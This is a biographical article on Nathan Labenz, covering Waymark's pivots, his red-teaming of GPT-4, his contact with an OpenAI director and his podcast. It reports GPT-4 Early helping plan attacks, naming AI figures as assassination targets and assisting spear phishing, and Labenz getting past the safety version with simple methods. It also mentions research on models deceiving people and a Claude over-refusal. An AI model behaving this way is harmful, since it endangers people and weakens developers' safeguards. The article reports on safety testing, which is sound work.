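# Nathan Labenz: From Waymark Co-founder to Host of The Cognitive Revolution

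## Education, early companies and the turn to AI at Waymark

Nathan Labenz is an American entrepreneur who co-founded the Detroit company now called Waymark, which makes software for producing video advertisements. In 2022 he tested the AI model GPT-4 for its developer, OpenAI, before its public release. Since 2023 he has hosted *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast about AI.

### Harvard and a writing business

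Labenz comes from Clinton Township, Michigan. He graduated from Chippewa Valley High School in 2002 as valedictorian, and from Harvard in 2006 with a degree in chemistry. These details come from the biography in Startup Grind's *Nathan Labenz (Stik.com)* (2013), an announcement for a talk in Detroit. A 2012 interview in the Detroit Free Press gives the same graduation years.

Labenz's degree was almost certainly in chemistry. The careers charity 80,000 Hours introduced Labenz on its podcast in 2023 as someone who had studied chemistry at Harvard, and Labenz did not correct this. The biography on The Cognitive Revolution's *About* page has "a background in philosophy", which probably describes an interest. A nearly identical biography for a 2025 conference, on the scheduling site Sched, has "a background in science" instead.

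After graduating, Labenz started his first business, an online writing service, while travelling in South America. He then worked briefly in New York for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, on financial services and healthcare. *Nathan Labenz*, a profile on the career-history site The Org, dates the consulting job to 2007. The writing service had more influence on his later work. Burns (2012), in *From The Valley To The Motor City*, reported that running a business on the side taught Labenz the value of word-of-mouth referrals. Burns places that business in Labenz's student years, while the other accounts place it after graduation.

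### Stik

The idea about referrals became Stik, which Labenz launched in San Francisco in November 2010 with Jay Gierak, a Harvard classmate who had also grown up around Detroit. Both had been housemates of Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg, and they built Stik on Facebook's data. The month Stik launched, Berman (2010) described in *New Service Aims To Help You Find Attorneys Through Your Facebook Friends* how users searched for a lawyer. They saw a list of lawyers connected to their Facebook friends, narrowed it by location, shared connections or recommendations, and messaged the one they liked.

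Reviews soon became the larger part of the service. A mortgage broker or estate agent created a profile and asked past customers for testimonials. Customers confirmed their identity through Facebook or LinkedIn, which made fake reviews harder to write. The broker or agent could then display the reviews on a website or in an email signature. Stik was free to use, and the company told Deadline Detroit in 2013 that it made money from premium subscriptions. Later that year, it added a prompt asking satisfied reviewers to recommend the professional to friends by email. Gierak told Stevenson in *Stik's Review Platform Adds Referral Product for Service Providers* that about one reviewer in ten did so.

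Silicon Valley investor Tim Draper's firm led a $500,000 seed round. In September 2012 the founders announced that they were moving to Detroit, and the Associated Press' *Downtown Detroit lands Silicon Valley tech firm* (2012) carried the news nationally. They said they chose Detroit because it had good programmers and designers, and Google and Facebook were not there to outbid a small company for them. Funding was also a factor. Labenz later said in Xconomy's *Detroit Startups Stik.com and UpTo Raise Key Financing Rounds* that Detroit Venture Partners had already committed to investing when the company moved. Six months after the announcement, that firm and North Coast Technology Ventures jointly led a $2.3 million round for Stik, according to DBusiness' *Stik.com Secures $2.3M in Financing to Expand*.

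Stik grew quickly, but its revenue remained small. It had four to six people at the time of the move (accounts differ) and 25 by April 2014, when it also had more than 2.5 million reviews and recommendations and just under 200,000 businesses and professionals using the site. Labenz told Zemke, in *Stik expands staff to 25 as it preps for new product launch*, that recurring revenue had grown roughly tenfold from only a few thousand dollars a month at the start of 2013. A few tens of thousands of dollars a month can hardly have paid 25 people, so the company was presumably still relying on its investors' money, and it needed a better way to earn from its reviews.

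### SocialProof and the Facebook rule change

Stik's next product came about largely by chance. The company had built a custom version of its review software for General Motors, and the founders realised that other large companies would pay for the same thing. They launched it in the summer of 2014 as SocialProof, with Labenz as chief executive and Gierak as president. Small Business Computing's *SocialProof Boosts Word-of-Mouth Marketing* (2014) listed Quicken Loans and Farmers Insurance among the early clients. Steve Case, the former head of America Online, had invested $100,000 that June after Labenz won the Detroit leg of Case's touring competition for start-ups.

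SocialProof collected reviews from a client's customers, analysed them alongside the reviewers' demographic data, and turned the best into advertisements. These were valuable because SocialProof could show a customer's praise to that customer's own Facebook friends, who had more reason to trust it than strangers would. The company said its advertisements got up to 13 times the engagement of ordinary promotional ones. That figure is a best case from the company's own data, though its client list suggests that large companies found the pitch convincing.

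The product depended on Facebook sharing each customer's list of friends. A few months after Case's visit, Facebook changed its rules and stopped sharing those lists. "So the targeting piece was no longer possible," Labenz recalled in Xconomy's *Facebook Rule Change Inspires New Path for Video Ad Startup Waymark*. SocialProof still had the reviews and the software to turn them into advertisements, but it could no longer target customers' friends, which was what had made the advertisements special.

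### Waymark

Labenz responded by proposing that SocialProof, which had made about 10,000 small campaigns for one big client, instead make one advertisement each for 10,000 small clients. Most small businesses had no way to produce video, which he expected to become the main form of advertising on Facebook.

The new product, Waymark, needed only a business's phone number to make a short video advertisement. In about ten seconds, the software searched the internet for the business's website, social media profiles and customer reviews, picked out photographs and phrases, and set them to music. It used some AI to find the best parts of reviews and identify what was in a photograph. "We're not, like, an A.I. pioneer," Labenz told Xconomy, explaining that Waymark applied technology that companies such as Google had already developed. The company had 22 employees by then, and Google chose it as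 one of 13 North American start-ups to present to investors at Google's annual demo day, where it won an audience award.

Labenz called this "a classic pivot story" and said the repurposing took two weeks. The whole change seems to have taken longer, since Facebook's change came within months of June 2014 and Waymark gives 2017 as the year of its launch. Reworking the software may have taken two weeks once the idea was in place, but that leaves most of the interval unexplained.

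The same history accounts for most of the confusion about the company's age. The financial data site Zonebourse lists Labenz and Gierak as founding Waymark in 2010, the year they launched Stik, and its business description still describes Stik. Waymark's *We're on a Mission* gives the year as 2017, when the video product came out. *Find your next job at a growing startup*, from the investment firm Revolution, gives 2012 as the founding year, directly above Waymark's own statement that it launched in 2017. The 2012 date is unexplained, but it matches the move to Detroit. The company has had three products, and each date is reasonable for some part of its history.

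### What to say in the video

By 2020, Waymark's customers were making few videos because they did not know what to put in them, a problem that better design could not fix. When the company asked how to make the editor easier, they said it was already easy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4, and Potential Dangers*, Labenz compared the situation to a word processor, which anybody can use even though writing is still hard. According to OpenAI's customer case study, *Waymark*, the company's research found that two in three users struggled with what to say.

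Waymark's copywriters had written a stock script for each of the main industries, but a script meant for all plumbers included little about any particular one, so customers had to fill in a lot themselves. The company then built a feature that assembled scripts by fixed rules, but the results were still too generic. Frequent users spent too long rewriting them, and others gave up.

Labenz had also been trying AI for about a decade, but "basically nothing really ever worked," he told 80,000 Hours. In 2011 he wrote a text classifier by hand that sorted documents by the pairs and triplets of words in them. In 2017 he hired a graduate student to work on abstractive summarisation, in which software summarises a text in new words. Waymark could then have condensed everything a business had put online into a few lines of advertising.

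GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was different because it could write. It is a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it is given. Labenz immediately saw that this was relevant to Waymark's problem, but the company could not get usable scripts from it at first. It later got them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves.

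A model turns input into output using a very large set of numbers called weights. The original training sets the weights using an enormous body of general text, and fine-tuning adjusts them using perhaps a hundred examples of a single task. For Waymark, each example would pair facts about a business with a good script for it. After enough examples, the model can produce similar scripts without an explanation of what a Waymark script is.

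Waymark repeatedly fine-tuned a model on a set of examples it had collected and cleaned up, looked for cases where the model failed, and added examples to cover them. Labenz said in late 2023 that about 100 examples were enough for scriptwriting if they were varied and well chosen, and that a training run usually cost less than a dollar, or perhaps a couple of dollars. Training had been much more expensive not long before. Choosing and repairing the examples probably took most of the effort.

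Script length helps explain why it took so long. Waymark makes 30-second commercials, so the words have to fit the time, and the models of that period could not count. Asked for five words, they might write three or seven. If an announcer reads 150 words a minute, a 30-second script holds 75 words, or fifteen lines of five. With seven words on every line, the script would run for 42 seconds, and with three it would run for 18. In practice the long and short lines would partly cancel out, but each line also has to fit the picture that goes with it.

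Telling the model to write five words did not work because it was bad at counting. A model trained on scripts of the right length, however, will tend to write scripts of about that length without counting. If scripts still run too long, as they may for businesses with long names, the remedy is to add scripts of the right length for such businesses and train the model again. Labenz called getting the length right "a real pain", and in 2022 he was still using word counts to test new models.

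Waymark had a first working version in late 2021. Labenz has said it "still kind of sucked", though it was better than a blank page. Early in 2022 the company signed up for OpenAI's Innovation License, which Labenz described in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. For a couple of thousand dollars a month, customers got an account manager and an engineer's help in working out what to do with the models. Waymark was soon giving OpenAI feedback more than asking it for advice. OpenAI later dropped the programme because its product was selling without such help.

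OpenAI's case study is much more positive than Labenz's recollection. OpenAI wrote that Waymark's users receive original scripts in seconds, and quoted the company's chief executive as saying that customers spend "far less time editing". OpenAI published the piece to attract other customers and gave no figures for the time saved. The two accounts are compatible if the case study describes a later, better version than the one from 2021.

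### A new chief executive

By the time of that case study, Labenz was no longer chief executive. Once the first scripts worked, he decided that Waymark would do nothing else until it had learned to use the technology. The company was strong in design and web software but had no AI specialists, so Labenz, who was the keenest to do the job, took it on himself. He set aside his other duties, cancelled board meetings and instead invited the directors to an "AI 101" course he had made for the staff, which one of them attended. By his own account, his colleagues thought he had gone a little crazy.

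That lasted about six months. The AI work was starting to pay off, but other parts of the company were suffering from lack of attention. Labenz chose the research over running the business and promoted a longtime colleague and friend, Alex Persky-Stern, to replace him. Zonebourse lists Persky-Stern's start date as 01/07/2022, which on a French-language site means 1 July. A data feed is weak evidence by itself, but the date agrees with Labenz's recollection that the handover came a couple of months before he got access to OpenAI's next model at the end of August.

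Labenz is the only source for the reasons behind the change. His accounts in two interviews are consistent, and they do him little credit as a manager, which is some reason to believe them. Persky-Stern told Chowdhry (2024), in *Waymark*, about earlier jobs at Stik and SocialProof, which supports the description of Persky-Stern as a longtime colleague, but did not discuss the handover. Persky-Stern did describe keeping up with the newest technology but building only what is of clear value to customers, which sounds like a correction to the cancelled board meetings.

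Waymark has done well under that arrangement, at least by its own figures. In the same interview, Persky-Stern said that the company was profitable and growing fast, with no recent outside funding. Persky-Stern also said that its customers had generated more than a million videos and that advertisers had spent over $200 million on campaigns using Waymark's videos. Waymark's own revenue would be much smaller. The partners Persky-Stern named, including Paramount, Scripps and Spectrum, are media companies that sell advertising to local businesses. The Financial Times put Waymark on its 2024 list of the fastest-growing companies in the Americas. In June 2025 Waymark (2025) announced another product, Waymark Cinematic, which uses newer generative AI to make more film-like advertisements.

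It is hard to say how much of this growth came from the bet on GPT-3, since the company has not published revenue from before and after. But Persky-Stern attributed the growth to riding "the AI wave", close to the phrase Labenz had used with the board. The more immediate effect for Labenz was free time, so when OpenAI offered Waymark early access to the model that became GPT-4, he could drop everything else to test it.

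## Testing GPT-4 and going to OpenAI's board

Labenz received OpenAI's email around midnight at the end of August 2022. Waymark was in the customer preview because it had given useful feedback on earlier models. The email encouraged customers to try the new model, which OpenAI was not yet calling GPT-4, on more than their existing uses. Labenz was already in bed, but he got up and tested it for hours.

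He started with the tasks that had given Waymark the most trouble. The new model wrote a usable script from instructions alone, without fine-tuning. It could also count. When he asked for opening sentences of children's stories that were exactly seven words long, every one had seven words. Within two days he told OpenAI that the model's importance could not be overstated.

OpenAI's staff were less sure. In a customer interview, they asked Labenz whether the model might be useful in knowledge work, and he answered that he already preferred it to visiting a doctor. They replied that earlier models had also seemed important to them but had not caught on. After about two weeks, he asked whether OpenAI had a safety review he could join. OpenAI let him join its red team, a group that looks for harmful or unsafe behaviour in a system before release.

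In an essay the following year, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz wrote that he tested the model without pay for 80 hours a week over two months, which comes to more than 600 hours. Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* that the testers each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work, and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Labenz therefore knew the model much better than most of the red team did, though he also had a greater stake in the model being important.

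### Replaying real consultations

Language models can state false things fluently, and a person who knows little about a subject will often miss the errors. Labenz knew little about medicine or law, so he replayed consultations he had already had with professionals. He told the model which professional to play, described his problem as he had at the time, and answered its questions. He could then compare its advice with what the doctor, dentist or lawyer had said. He ran about 20 role-plays, including some in which the model played a car mechanic or a hardware shop assistant.

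When Labenz described his GPT-4 tests on The Cognitive Revolution in March 2023, one of his favourite examples involved a dentist. Years earlier, the dentist had stuck a lump of white material to the back of one of Labenz's teeth, expecting his tongue to press on it and move the tooth. Labenz eventually asked another dentist to deal with it. In the tests, he described the same situation to GPT-4.

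The model replied that there were several possibilities, none of which sounded like standard or evidence-based dentistry. It mentioned that for one of them, dentists often harden the material with ultraviolet light. Labenz had not mentioned a light, but now he remembered one. When he asked what to do, the model advised having the lump ground off, as the second dentist had done. It said the dentist would numb the area with an injection first, but the second dentist had not.

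This was good advice about an odd problem, but the detail about the light is less remarkable than Labenz thought. Dentists routinely harden fillings with light, so the model only had to recognise a common material in an unusual place. Labenz was also both patient and judge, he worked from memory, and the model's advice matching one dentist's doesn't establish that it was correct. Still, he said that most of his successes came without adjusting the instructions, which makes it less likely that he was remembering a few lucky results.

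Labenz called GPT-4's intelligence "human-level, but not human-like." The model was better than the average person at most tasks and close to experts on routine work, where an accepted right answer exists. It had some information about almost every subject. But he looked hard for cases where it consistently beat experts and found none, and it produced no new scientific ideas. OpenAI had asked testers not to run automated benchmarks, so he tried individual questions by hand. He put its science and mathematics at about the level of an undergraduate late in their degree.

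The results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fit that verdict well. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam and got 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, got 70% on MMLU. Yet GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems. OpenAI found that the later stages of training made little difference to exam performance, so the scores probably apply to the version Labenz used.

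He saw plenty of limits in the model. It could process only about 45 minutes of conversation at a time and had no information about events after roughly 2021. It also sometimes made things up. When it recommended a replacement bulb for the old light fittings in his basement, the bulb existed and he bought it, but the link it gave did not work.

In his most ambitious experiment, Labenz tried to get around the memory limit with a program that let the model split a goal into parts and pass each part to a fresh copy of itself, which could search the web and run code. The model understood the arrangement immediately. Labenz asked whether Queen Elizabeth II, who had just died, was still alive. The program found the right pages, but the model had written code that looked for one exact phrase in the headline. The phrase was not there, so the program answered that she was alive, and a final checking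 step approved the answer.

Labenz decided that a model with these weaknesses was unlikely to escape human control. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help. It similarly concluded that the model probably could not yet do so, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks.

### Why the model refused almost nothing

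The model was also open to misuse. The version Labenz first saw, which OpenAI later called GPT-4 Early, refused almost nothing. It wrote racist and sexist material and helped plan attacks. In one conversation it recommended assassinating leading figures in AI and named them. When Labenz tried older models, they answered some of the same questions, but too superficially to be of much help. GPT-4 Early could also answer follow-up questions.

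The behaviour came from how OpenAI had trained it. After its original training, a language model can only continue text. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. People first write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The model then produces several answers to the same request, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Finally, the reward model scores the first model's answers, and training adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

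Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, and the model produces one refusal and one clear set of instructions. If OpenAI has asked people only to pick the answer that best satisfies the user, they will rank the instructions higher. The reward model learns to do the same, and training then pushes the model towards complying. The procedure distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones only if the people ranking the answers do. Labenz called the resulting model "purely helpful".

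To fix this, a developer has to change which answers score highly. For the released version of GPT-4, OpenAI told its raters to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. It also used GPT-4 to grade answers against written rules, rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. Without the reward for answering safe requests, a model could score well by refusing too much.

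Labenz had to infer how OpenAI trained the early version, because the company told testers nothing about its methods. The system card mostly supports his inference. In it, OpenAI described GPT-4 Early as a version trained to follow instructions, with minimal safety measures, and printed examples of it answering dangerous requests. But OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4 Early tended to be overcautious and refuse innocuous requests, which is hard to reconcile with what Labenz saw. He tested three or four versions in two months, so OpenAI may have used the name "GPT-4 Early" for more than one of them.

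Late in the two months, OpenAI gave the testers a "safety" version that it expected to refuse every prohibited category of request. This version refused the bluntest requests, but Labenz got the old behaviour back within minutes using simple methods. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the problem, and he sent them screenshots.

### Going to the board

By this time Labenz was more worried about OpenAI than about GPT-4. He told the company that he supported releasing the model because he expected it to do much more good than harm. He was concerned about its successor, because the models were quickly becoming more powerful and the one attempt he had seen to control them did not work.

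The red team did not reassure him either. By his account, only about half of its members were active, few knew how to get good results from a language model, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions a model had to meet before release, and what it would do if it could not control a more powerful one. The staff were friendly and said they had a plan but could not discuss it.

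Labenz told them this put him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone beyond them. They neither encouraged him nor told him not to. He then described the model to a few friends in AI safety research, who had heard rumours about it but no reliable account. They advised him to speak to OpenAI's board. The company belonged to a nonprofit, and they believed several of the nonprofit's directors were there because they took the dangers of AI seriously.

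One of the friends put him in touch with a director, whom he has never named. Labenz had expected to compare notes about the model, but the director had not tried it. The director had only seen a demonstration and heard that the model was good, Labenz said in the episode that 80,000 Hours later replayed, and was confident of getting access if needed. Labenz had been using it for two months as an ordinary customer. He urged the director to try it and to find out whether OpenAI's controls were keeping up with its models, and the director promised to look into it.

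Soon afterwards, the red team's organisers asked Labenz to join a video call. Another tester he had consulted had told them about his conversations, and they removed him from the programme for talking to people outside the company. The director then wrote that OpenAI's team had reported "indiscretions" on his part, and that the director would take the matter up internally from there.

OpenAI had a reasonable objection, since Labenz had described an unreleased product to outsiders. But he had warned its staff that he planned to escalate, and they had neither answered his questions nor suggested anyone else he could ask. Going to a director was about the most restrained option left. OpenAI removed him at the end of his two months, so it lost little of his testing, but he then had no way to learn whether the director had found anything.

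### A better opinion of OpenAI

Labenz thought about going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress but decided to wait, partly because he could always tell the story later. He had reason to be glad of that within weeks, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4. The choice suggested to him that the company was trying out its safety measures on a weaker model first. He ran his old red-team tests on ChatGPT the first day. Users soon found many ways around its restrictions, but this took some ingenuity, whereas almost any attempt had worked on the safety version.

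Other evidence followed in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us". Labenz learned that teams at Microsoft had been studying GPT-4 in depth while the red team was testing it, and wrote that he would probably have worked less hard if he had known. In July OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling far more capable systems and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI also joined other developers in committing to outside testing before release.

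ChatGPT is the strongest item on this list because Labenz could check it himself, while the July commitments were promises OpenAI had yet to keep. OpenAI's own measurements support the view that it had made progress by the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content.

He also wrote to OpenAI that keeping testers so uninformed was risky, because some of them might become radicalised. The company replied that it had learned from the experience and would do some things differently. Its testing programme later grew, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* records work with more than 100 outside testers on that model, which was released in 2024.

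Labenz still had one complaint. While on the red team, he had reported that the model would help with spear phishing, in which a fraudster tricks a chosen person into giving up private information. He repeated the test on each new version of GPT-4, and the model kept helping even though his request made the criminal purpose obvious. He reported it each time, and OpenAI thanked him. The version released in November 2023 finally refused the obvious request but accepted a milder one. Labenz thought OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost, and wondered what the formal report had been for.

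OpenAI had made building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people) the first of its core values. More broadly, Labenz thought the company should question that goal while its controls lagged so far behind its models.

### What the first account left out

Labenz first told the story on The Cognitive Revolution two weeks after GPT-4's release. He described the tests, the missing safeguards, his unanswered questions and the concerned reports he had sent to OpenAI's staff and some of its leaders, but did not mention the director or his own removal. He said only that "eventually the program wound down", which was misleading because his own part had ended on a video call, and the Financial Times reported that the red team's work lasted six months.

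OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Labenz told the rest of his story in an episode of The Cognitive Revolution recorded four days later, while the dispute was still going on. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman soon returned as chief executive.

Labenz said he had waited because he thought that at any earlier point the story would have looked like an attack on OpenAI, however carefully he told it. He also did not want to advertise the phishing problem to criminals, and he worried about damaging Waymark's relationship with OpenAI, which still featured the company on its website. That business interest in staying quiet makes his omission in March easier to understand. By November many people were trying to explain the dismissal, and he thought his experience might help.

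Labenz said his warning might, at most, have planted a seed for Altman's firing. In their conversation, he said, the director had not grasped how important GPT-4 was, and he suggested that a board kept so poorly informed might come to see Altman as less than candid. He also blamed the director for not trying the model.

### How well the story holds up

Labenz was on the red team. OpenAI thanked him by name in the system card, and Murgia listed him among the testers the Financial Times interviewed. His estimate of the team's size is lower than other sources suggest. He told the Future of Life Institute in May 2023 that it had 20 to 30 people, while Murgia reported 50, and OpenAI wrote that it had engaged more than 50 experts and thanked 41 testers by name. Most likely, Labenz counted the people he saw in the team's chat channel during his two months, and others joined later or worked elsewhere.

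The same difference in timing may explain why other testers had a higher opinion of the project. Murgia found that many of them considered OpenAI's safety assessment rigorous, and that those testing security saw the model's answers become considerably safer over time. Labenz had left before most of that happened. However, another member of the team, Aviv Ovadya, also argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that such testing had to go further. OpenAI wrote that it had picked testers for their expertise in particular risks, which fits Labenz's complaint that few were skilled with language models.

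The accounts of the conversation with the director and of the removal come only from Labenz. Neither OpenAI nor any former director appears to have commented publicly on either. Labenz warned that he had replayed the director's words so often that his memory of them might be corrupted. He may therefore have the exact wording wrong, but he is unlikely to be wrong about whether the director had used the model, since that was what shocked him.

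Later accounts of the board make the story more believable. Fortune (2024) reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that he had not told the board about ChatGPT's release and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes several times. According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), Keach Hagey wrote in her book *The Optimist* that directors found Altman had misstated safety approvals for additions to GPT-4, and that nobody had told them about a Microsoft test in India. These accounts describe a board that often lacked information about OpenAI's products, but they do not mention Labenz.

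His suggestion about the dismissal is less well supported. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours admired the episode enough to replay about an hour of it, but he cautioned at the start that nearly everyone involved had denied that a specific disagreement over safety caused the dismissal, and that the journalists who had investigated agreed. Wiblin thought the directors might still have doubted whether OpenAI's leaders treated their work with enough seriousness or integrity. Labenz's story fits that explanation better, because he complained that nobody had made sure the board understood what the company had built.

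## The Cognitive Revolution and the idea of an AI scout

About three months after OpenAI removed him from the red team, Labenz started the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Erik Torenberg, an investor and media entrepreneur who had helped build the technology site Product Hunt. The first episode, *The Pixel Revolution with Playground AI's Suhail Doshi*, came out on 3 February 2023.

Doshi's company made images from written descriptions, and Labenz opened by explaining the method. Developers take many captioned pictures, add noise to them, and train a model to predict what each would look like with slightly less noise. Anyone can then start from pure noise and run the model repeatedly until a new picture appears. The hosts asked whether this would make the best artists more valuable and hurt the middling ones. Doshi told The Cognitive Revolution that it made him think of the drum machine,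 which led to hip hop while bands carried on as before. He had also received death threats for saying that AI art is art.

Labenz had been reading about the dangers of AI since about 2007, when he came across Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He thought of this danger like an asteroid strike, unlikely but something a few people should still be watching for. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Zooming Out on AI, from the Nick Halaris Show*, he recalled that he gave those people small donations but did not join them because their research was so mathematical. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Upside and Downside Case for AI*, the podcast's second episode, he said he was not going to lock himself in a basement for years and come out with a theorem that made AI safe.

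His work at Waymark had given him a different kind of expertise, in what the models could do in practice. In that episode, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, he told listeners that AI was "the real deal". Some of his confidence must have come from testing a model his listeners had not seen.

The podcast's name compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. Labenz considered computers, mobile phones and electricity as precedents and thought all three too small. People once did physical work with muscles fueled by food, then learned to do far more of it with machines fueled by coal. He expected people to hand over mental work to AI in the same way. He didn't claim to know where this would lead, and doubted that James Watt, working on an early steam engine, could have predicted industrial society.

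This doubt influenced his choice of guests. He wanted people "already living in the future", each with a plan for changing one corner of the world, such as the founder of Replika, which offers a virtual friend. They were probably too busy with their own products to see the whole picture, but he hoped to piece it together from many interviews. Torenberg's model was Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast that explains the news and stages debates. The podcast's early website, *One of Business Insider's Top AI Podcasts*, lists an April 2023 debate in which two guests from AI start-ups argued with the hosts over an open letter about pausing AI development.

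### Format and sponsors

Most episodes are long interviews, and Labenz likes to prepare from original material. Before interviewing a researcher from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, he spent a night reading published transcripts of models' reasoning. Some included suspicions that the model was being tested. He described this in August on *AI in the AM* (2026), the podcast's live offshoot.

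Labenz also makes episodes in which he is the expert. Some answer listeners' questions, and others belong to the AI Scouting Report, which began in 2023 as a video course on how current AI works and what it can do. Torenberg joined him for the course, and The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Scouting Report Part 3* covers the likely effects on society. Wiblin called the course one of the best resources he had found that year. Labenz has since given updated reports to particular audiences. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Scouting Report*, given to lawyers on a certificate course in San Francisco, sorted recent developments into good, bad and weird, from models' progress in mathematics to their growing tendency to deceive people.

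Advertising has supported the podcast from the start. Its first sponsor, Omneky, uses AI to make advertisements, which is close to Waymark's business. Oracle and the search company Brave were sponsors in 2024. By June 2026, the sponsors included the financial company Mercury and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Anthropic's sponsorship is a conflict of interest, because Labenz covers the company regularly. He still criticised it in the June highlights of The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), which carried an advertisement for Claude. He reported that Claude had refused a request it should have accepted, and that he was "not that impressed" by how leading developers planned to control their next systems. A subtler influence, such as one on his choice of guests, would be harder to detect.

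### Audience and ownership

Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners in December 2023 that the show, in its first year, was the third most popular podcast among AI developers in a recent survey. He did not say who ran the survey or how many developers answered. Gene Kim, who introduced Labenz's *Research Revealing Deception And Scheming In LLMs* (2025) at a technology conference, said he had listened to nearly every episode.

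The total audience is harder to estimate. In *Turpentine's newest VC podcast*, Torenberg reported a million downloads, but that figure covered all eight shows on his network, Turpentine. On Castbox, a small listening app, Torenberg and Labenz's *The Cognitive Revolution* (2023) had 509 subscribers and 24,133 plays in April 2026, though most listeners probably use larger services. The show's output is better documented. MyPodcastData's *The Cognitive Revolution* recorded 352 episodes by June 2026. The show began as a weekly podcast but has averaged two episodes a week.

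Torenberg launched Turpentine in June 2023, and the podcast became part of it. In April 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz bought Turpentine and made Torenberg a general partner. In *Introducing Erik Torenberg*, Andreessen and Torenberg (2025) recalled that the firm had sometimes called itself "a media company that monetizes via investing", but they did not mention The Cognitive Revolution.

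The purchase therefore gave an investor in technology companies control of the podcast's network. The firm may not have acquired the podcast itself, since a network can sell advertising for a show without owning it. The podcast's feed still described it as a Turpentine show in June 2026, though such descriptions often go out of date.

The hosting has changed more clearly. Labenz still introduced Torenberg as his co-host in 2024, but by November 2026 The Cognitive Revolution's home page named only Labenz. The two have stayed on good terms. After the purchase, Labenz joined Torenberg on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast to discuss whether AI progress was slowing, and he also released the conversation as *Is AI Stalling Out?* on The Cognitive Revolution.

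### Going live

Labenz's regular partner is now Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who builds AI software and writes about AI on Twitter. The podcast's first live broadcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show*, was a review of the year. Labenz and Narayanan named the format in their third stream together, The Cognitive Revolution's *Welcome to AI in the AM*, in April 2026. Their guests included the founders of Andon Labs, whose AI agent had hired human staff and was running a shop in San Francisco with a 2.6-star rating.

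In June the pair began broadcasting most weekday mornings and cutting the material into highlights. They relaunched the show in August with four live mornings and nine guests. Labenz had said in April that it might become a separate podcast, but in November its episodes still alternated with his interviews on the main feed. The show's site, AI:AM, describes Narayanan as leaning towards putting AI to use and Labenz towards research, safety and the risks of rapid progress.

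AI does much of the production. In the podcast's second episode, Torenberg wondered when AI would replace the hosts and whether the audience would notice. The following year, an AI clone of Labenz's voice read an introduction while he was in Brazil. By July 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*, AI was choosing the clips and writing the narration, which the cloned voice read. An AI co-host named Q, which Narayanan had built, also asked a guest a question on air.

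In August the producers limited the narration to introducing material and left all judgements to the hosts and guests. Even so, the narration wrongly reported that researchers had stopped a cancer vaccine trial early on ethical grounds. The episode notes corrected this, but people who only listened would have missed the correction.

### The AI scout

Labenz calls himself an AI scout, someone who surveys the whole of AI and reports what is there without taking a side. The idea took shape during his red-team work, and he explained it to 80,000 Hours in 2023. He had aimed to have no major blind spots, and he thought he had managed this through 2022 and perhaps into early 2023. After that there was too much to follow, as the number of monthly research papers had nearly doubled in a year. He therefore wanted more people to try scouting and wondered whether an organisation could do it.

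By 2024, Labenz was calling the idea of an AI scout both "inspired" and "fundamentally flawed" in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*. He saw it as flawed because AI was spreading into so much of life that a scout would soon need to understand all of society. He carried on because he thought people were too confused about what AI could already do to make good decisions about it. For the same reason, he made few policy recommendations.

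Labenz also has opinions about the AI he scouts. He wants people to adopt useful AI quickly, and wants developers to be much more careful about building systems that outdo people at everything.

Self-driving cars are his favourite example of the first kind. In November 2023 he read out a study that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had done with its insurer, Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had driven 3.8 million miles with nobody at the wheel and no injury claims against them. Human drivers had 1.11 such claims per million miles, or about four over the same distance. If the cars were no safer than people, the chance of their having no claims would have been about 1.5%. Property damage claims were also about three-quarters lower. Labenz said he could not tell how much remote help the cars had received, but he thought a sane society would be trimming trees away from stop signs to help them.

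He was even keener on medical advice, because a patient can question a second opinion or take it to a doctor, whereas a passenger can't do much about a crash. His evidence was a study in which a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images beat human respondents on 934 difficult picture cases from a medical journal, though it also missed some obvious diagnoses. The researchers wanted more studies of doctors and AI working together, while Labenz wanted people to have the model immediately, especially those with no doctor. Picture cases are an easier test than a consultation because someone has already selected the relevant image, so the study supports using AI for a second opinion better than it supports replacing a doctor. Labenz said in 2024 that AI had not yet proven able to follow a patient over many visits.

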